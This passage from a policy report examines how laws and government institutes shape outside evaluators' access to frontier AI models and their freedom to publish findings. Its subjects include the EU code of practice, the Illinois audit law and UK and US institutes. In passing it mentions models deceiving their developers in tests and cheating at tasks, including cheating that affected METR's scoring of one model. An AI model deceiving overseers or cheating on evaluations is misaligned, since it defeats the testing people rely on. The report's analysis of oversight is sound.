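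Permanent access also has a drawback. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years will make friends there, absorb its assumptions and perhaps consider working for it. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating assessors that work with a single company after a set period. Rotation is compatible with permanent access if the right of access belongs to the role rather than to one organisation, so that a successor inherits it. Rotation would have to be fairly slow, though, because a new team would lack much of what the old one had learned about the company's systems. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, needed three visits to find out that PHASEONE was a name.

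## Do laws and government institutes give evaluators more freedom?

Companies can usually stop inviting outside evaluators, but a law could require outside tests and specify what evaluators may publish. The main rules in Europe and the United States each do only part of this. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must usually let outsiders test their riskiest models, but the public may see only the company's summary. From 2028, Illinois will make companies publish an outside auditor's report, but the auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and doesn't have to test a model.

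### Compliance audits and model tests

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that staff will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and that a senior manager will review the results before launch. A compliance auditor would check that the tests took place and that the manager reviewed the results. A model evaluator would run its own tests, and might find that the model gives dangerous help anyway. A developer can therefore pass an audit by following a weak framework. For example, UK AISI had been unable to check whether OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI followed its procedures when it made the fix, but still not have learned whether the fix worked.

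Lawmakers sometimes use one name for different kinds of evaluation. In an earlier version of California's SB 813, a "covered audit" could be either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against a safety standard, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Someone who read only that a model had passed a covered audit wouldn't know which kind it had passed.

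| Rule | Must an outsider test or audit? | Must anyone publish the result? | Who controls the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign | Yes, a test of the model, with two exceptions | The regulator gets a full report; the public gets a summary where the risk makes this necessary | The developer writes the summary; evaluators control their own findings, within their confidentiality obligations |
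| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Yes, within 30 days, with redactions | The auditor writes the report; the developer redacts it and adds a summary |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Only the developer's own transparency report | The developer |

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose a systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Signing the code is voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is binding law. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least about as safe as an existing model that counts as a safe reference. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business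 days, and couldn't appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for safer models should rarely cover a new flagship, because it requires benchmark scores no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. The exception for a failed search could matter more, since few organisations can do this work.

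The code would give many evaluators more time than they have had. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while METR had only three weeks for GPT-5 and less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Signatories also may not store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic already used settings that retained no data from outside evaluations.

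The code supports evaluators' freedom to publish most clearly in its rules for the Model Report, a safety document that each company that signs the code sends to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. Under the European Commission's text, companies must include any available reports by outside evaluators, in a way that lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". Including a report doesn't imply that the company agrees with it.

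However, the same clause protects existing confidentiality obligations, which evaluators usually take on in their contracts. If the contract makes the evaluator's own results confidential, as one of OpenAI's excerpts does, the evaluator can publish only what the contract allows. The code's definition of independence helps a little, because it requires an independent evaluator to be free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions, including through safeguards in the contract. A company's right to veto conclusions would be hard to reconcile with this, but the company could probably still insist on removing the evidence for them.

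The AI Office learns much more than the public. It gets the Model Report, usually by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those national security law requires. The company has to explain why it chose its evaluators, what access they had and whether their input affected its decision to proceed. If it used none, it has to justify that too. The company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but the company doesn't have to report separately what outside evaluators found. It could therefore send the AI Office an alarming outside report and give the public one mild sentence about it. Officials could still act on the full report, which they couldn't do if the finding had stayed inside the company.

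An evaluator that wanted to warn the AI Office directly would have weak protection. The code's examples of a healthy "risk culture" include a company not retaliating, through legal action or otherwise, against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired through work for the company. This might cover an outside evaluator, but it is an example of good practice rather than a firm commitment.

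### Illinois' audits

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. It was the first to require an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

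The auditor assesses whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's main requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, following it and issuing a transparency report with each new model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But the Act sets no minimum amount of outside testing, so the auditor can only check whether the developer did the outside testing it promised.

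The Act protects publication more strongly than most of the contracts evaluators have disclosed. The auditor writes and signs the report, and the developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

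The Act's grounds for redaction are much narrower than the companies' right to remove any non-public information from METR's Frontier Risk Report. When auditors examine documents, the developer can impose security rules to protect "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets. But confidential business information isn't among the grounds for redacting the published report, so an embarrassing incident that isn't a trade secret should probably stay in.

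The developer makes the redactions itself, though, and it isn't clear who would catch an excessive one. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests they might obtain one, but the section on audits gives them no explicit right to it. The auditor might notice that something important was missing, but the developer can impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, and the Act doesn't give the auditor a right to add a redaction statement.

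The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make payment depend on the audit's result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's sales of services built on Claude would prevent Faculty from auditing Anthropic.

The rules on transparency reports may matter more for system cards, because developers can put the required information in a card. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer turned an evaluator's warning into reassurance in its card, the attorney general could therefore sue over the wording.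 Suing over a difference in emphasis, such as that between the overview and the detailed section in the GPT-4 card, would be much harder.

The Act gives evaluators little direct help in raising an alarm. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, so an evaluator presumably could, if its contract allowed it. But a model's deception of its developer doesn't count as an incident when it happens in a test designed to bring it out, which is where evaluators usually see it.

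### California, New York and Congress

Neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires an outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under both laws, a large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law firm calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A company that uses third parties very little could presumably comply by saying so in its framework.

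California's governor approved two laws about evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to the state to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require any developer to obtain an evaluation. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws may help readers judge the evaluator who wrote a report, but that evaluator would still need a developer's invitation to see anything confidential.

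Connecticut offers companies an incentive instead. Under a pilot it approved in May 2026, the state can select up to five IVOs, and companies that pass a review can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. This could persuade more companies to accept a review, but it also gives them a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as not enacted in October. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An evaluator could rely on that immunity more safely than on a developer's promise not to sue. But the draft would also override some state AI laws, which might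 include Illinois' audit requirement.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an evaluator still needs a contract that gives it the right to publish, whatever the signatory companies intend.

### What government institutes can publish

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money and can publish under their own names, but they do depend on developers for early access. In an early account of its work, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that it had published results for four large language models and tested several models before release. It described itself partly as a constructive partner to developers, giving them feedback to improve their safeguards. This is useful when a developer can fix a flaw before launch, but it also gives the institute a reason, much like METR's, to protect the relationship.

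UK AISI also has its own secrets to protect. It handles developers' commercial information under government security rules, and uses code names for companies and for each pre-release test. Its national security work can draw on highly sensitive information about how an attack might happen and who might attempt it. It was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might concern national security. So UK AISI may leave a finding out of what it publishes for reasons unrelated to the developer, which might not have seen the finding either.

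Before UK AISI receives a model, it plans its experiments and drafts the report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. This internal practice could make a conclusion harder to soften, because anyone who later wanted a gentler headline would have to depart from a form the institute had already approved. The practice would protect readers better if UK AISI published these plans after the tests.

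The US institute, CAISI, has voluntary agreements to test models for national security risks before release, focusing on cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models. A system card that mentions CAISI therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, because a model could do well in these tests and still deceive its users or cheat at its work.

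President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency will administer. There are good reasons to classify a test of how well a model attacks computer networks, but if the results are classified too, a developer could truthfully write that the government had reviewed its model, and nobody could tell readers how the model had done. Under an ordinary contract, the developer can agree to release a result, but its agreement might not be enough to release a classified one.

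Politics also affects what the institutes can do. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump postponed a broader version of the order in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology leaders. The version he signed asks companies for 30 days to review their models and imposes no licensing. CAISI works for an administration that wants to promote American AI as well as test it, so its superiors might not welcome an alarming public finding. UK AISI faces diplomatic pressure because it tests American companies' models and has worked on joint testing with its US counterpart, and a harsh report could strain both relationships. The institutes are independent of developers but not of their governments, though none of the published cases shows either institute softening a finding for political or diplomatic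 reasons.

### Can voluntary terms secure independence?

Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few powerful companies, and that lawmakers should build institutions to replace that goodwill. In their proposal, the evaluator lists the information it needs before it starts. The body that approves evaluators, which could be public or standalone, checks that the request is proportionate. If the company objects, it can offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets online platforms propose other data when researchers ask for access.

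Disputes about the findings would go to a panel of other IVOs, and unresolved disagreements would stay in the record. An evaluator could also report, as a valid result, that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so companies would gain less by withholding information. For example, Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 would have been a formal outcome that Anthropic had to address. In practice, Anthropic could publish the refusal and proceed.

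But the proposal would give the public little to read. The company and the approving body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Bodies that settle disputes would get the parts relevant to their case, and developers and the organisations that use their models would each get the findings about their own systems. Anonymised findings from many evaluations would go to policymakers and to standards and certification bodies, and would contribute to public reporting on trends. For any single evaluation, the public would get only a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. METR's voluntary reports already contain more. A law based on this proposal could make evaluators more independent but leave readers with less detail, unless it treated the public statement as a minimum.

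Others worry that lawmakers will lock in rules before the methods are ready. UK AISI's view that the science can't yet certify a model as safe supports this concern, and METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate it. If a law had banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed when cheating counted as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, but would have exceeded the limit under either of the other two scoring methods, and developers and evaluators would have argued about scoring rules instead of safety.

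Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. They propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels aren't yet feasible, which would make a law requiring them impossible to meet for now. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors to be available at first under the Illinois rules, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done an audit. Kalkar and colleagues add that existing evaluators often share professional circles and ways of thinking with the companies' staff, which a legal mandate wouldn't change by itself.

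Voluntary terms have a mixed record. METR won the right to publish its Frontier Risk Report without the companies' approval, though no law required them to agree. AEF-1 also shows that evaluators can agree on standards without waiting for legislation. But Anthropic and OpenAI each set stricter terms for some of METR's later work. Companies can tighten voluntary terms in the next contract, and an evaluator has little bargaining power if its only alternative is to test the public model.

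The concern about immature methods is a strong argument against putting particular tests or pass marks into law, but a much weaker one against legal rules on publication. A law could ban vetoes, list the permitted grounds for redaction and guarantee evaluators the right to disclose what a company removed, regardless of how well anyone can measure a model. Illinois has already limited the grounds for redaction without prescribing any tests.

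Such rules could backfire if companies remained free to refuse access, because a company that could no longer veto a report might invite fewer evaluators. METR and Redwood feared this when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack. A right to publish would work best alongside a duty to accept outside tests, like the one in the EU code.

Somebody would still have to decide who is qualified and update the standards as methods improve. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. An evaluator would then have something to lose by being too lenient, as well as by upsetting the developer. The non-profit would need enough access to check some of the work itself, because outsiders may not be able to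 tell a lenient report from an accurate report on a safe model.
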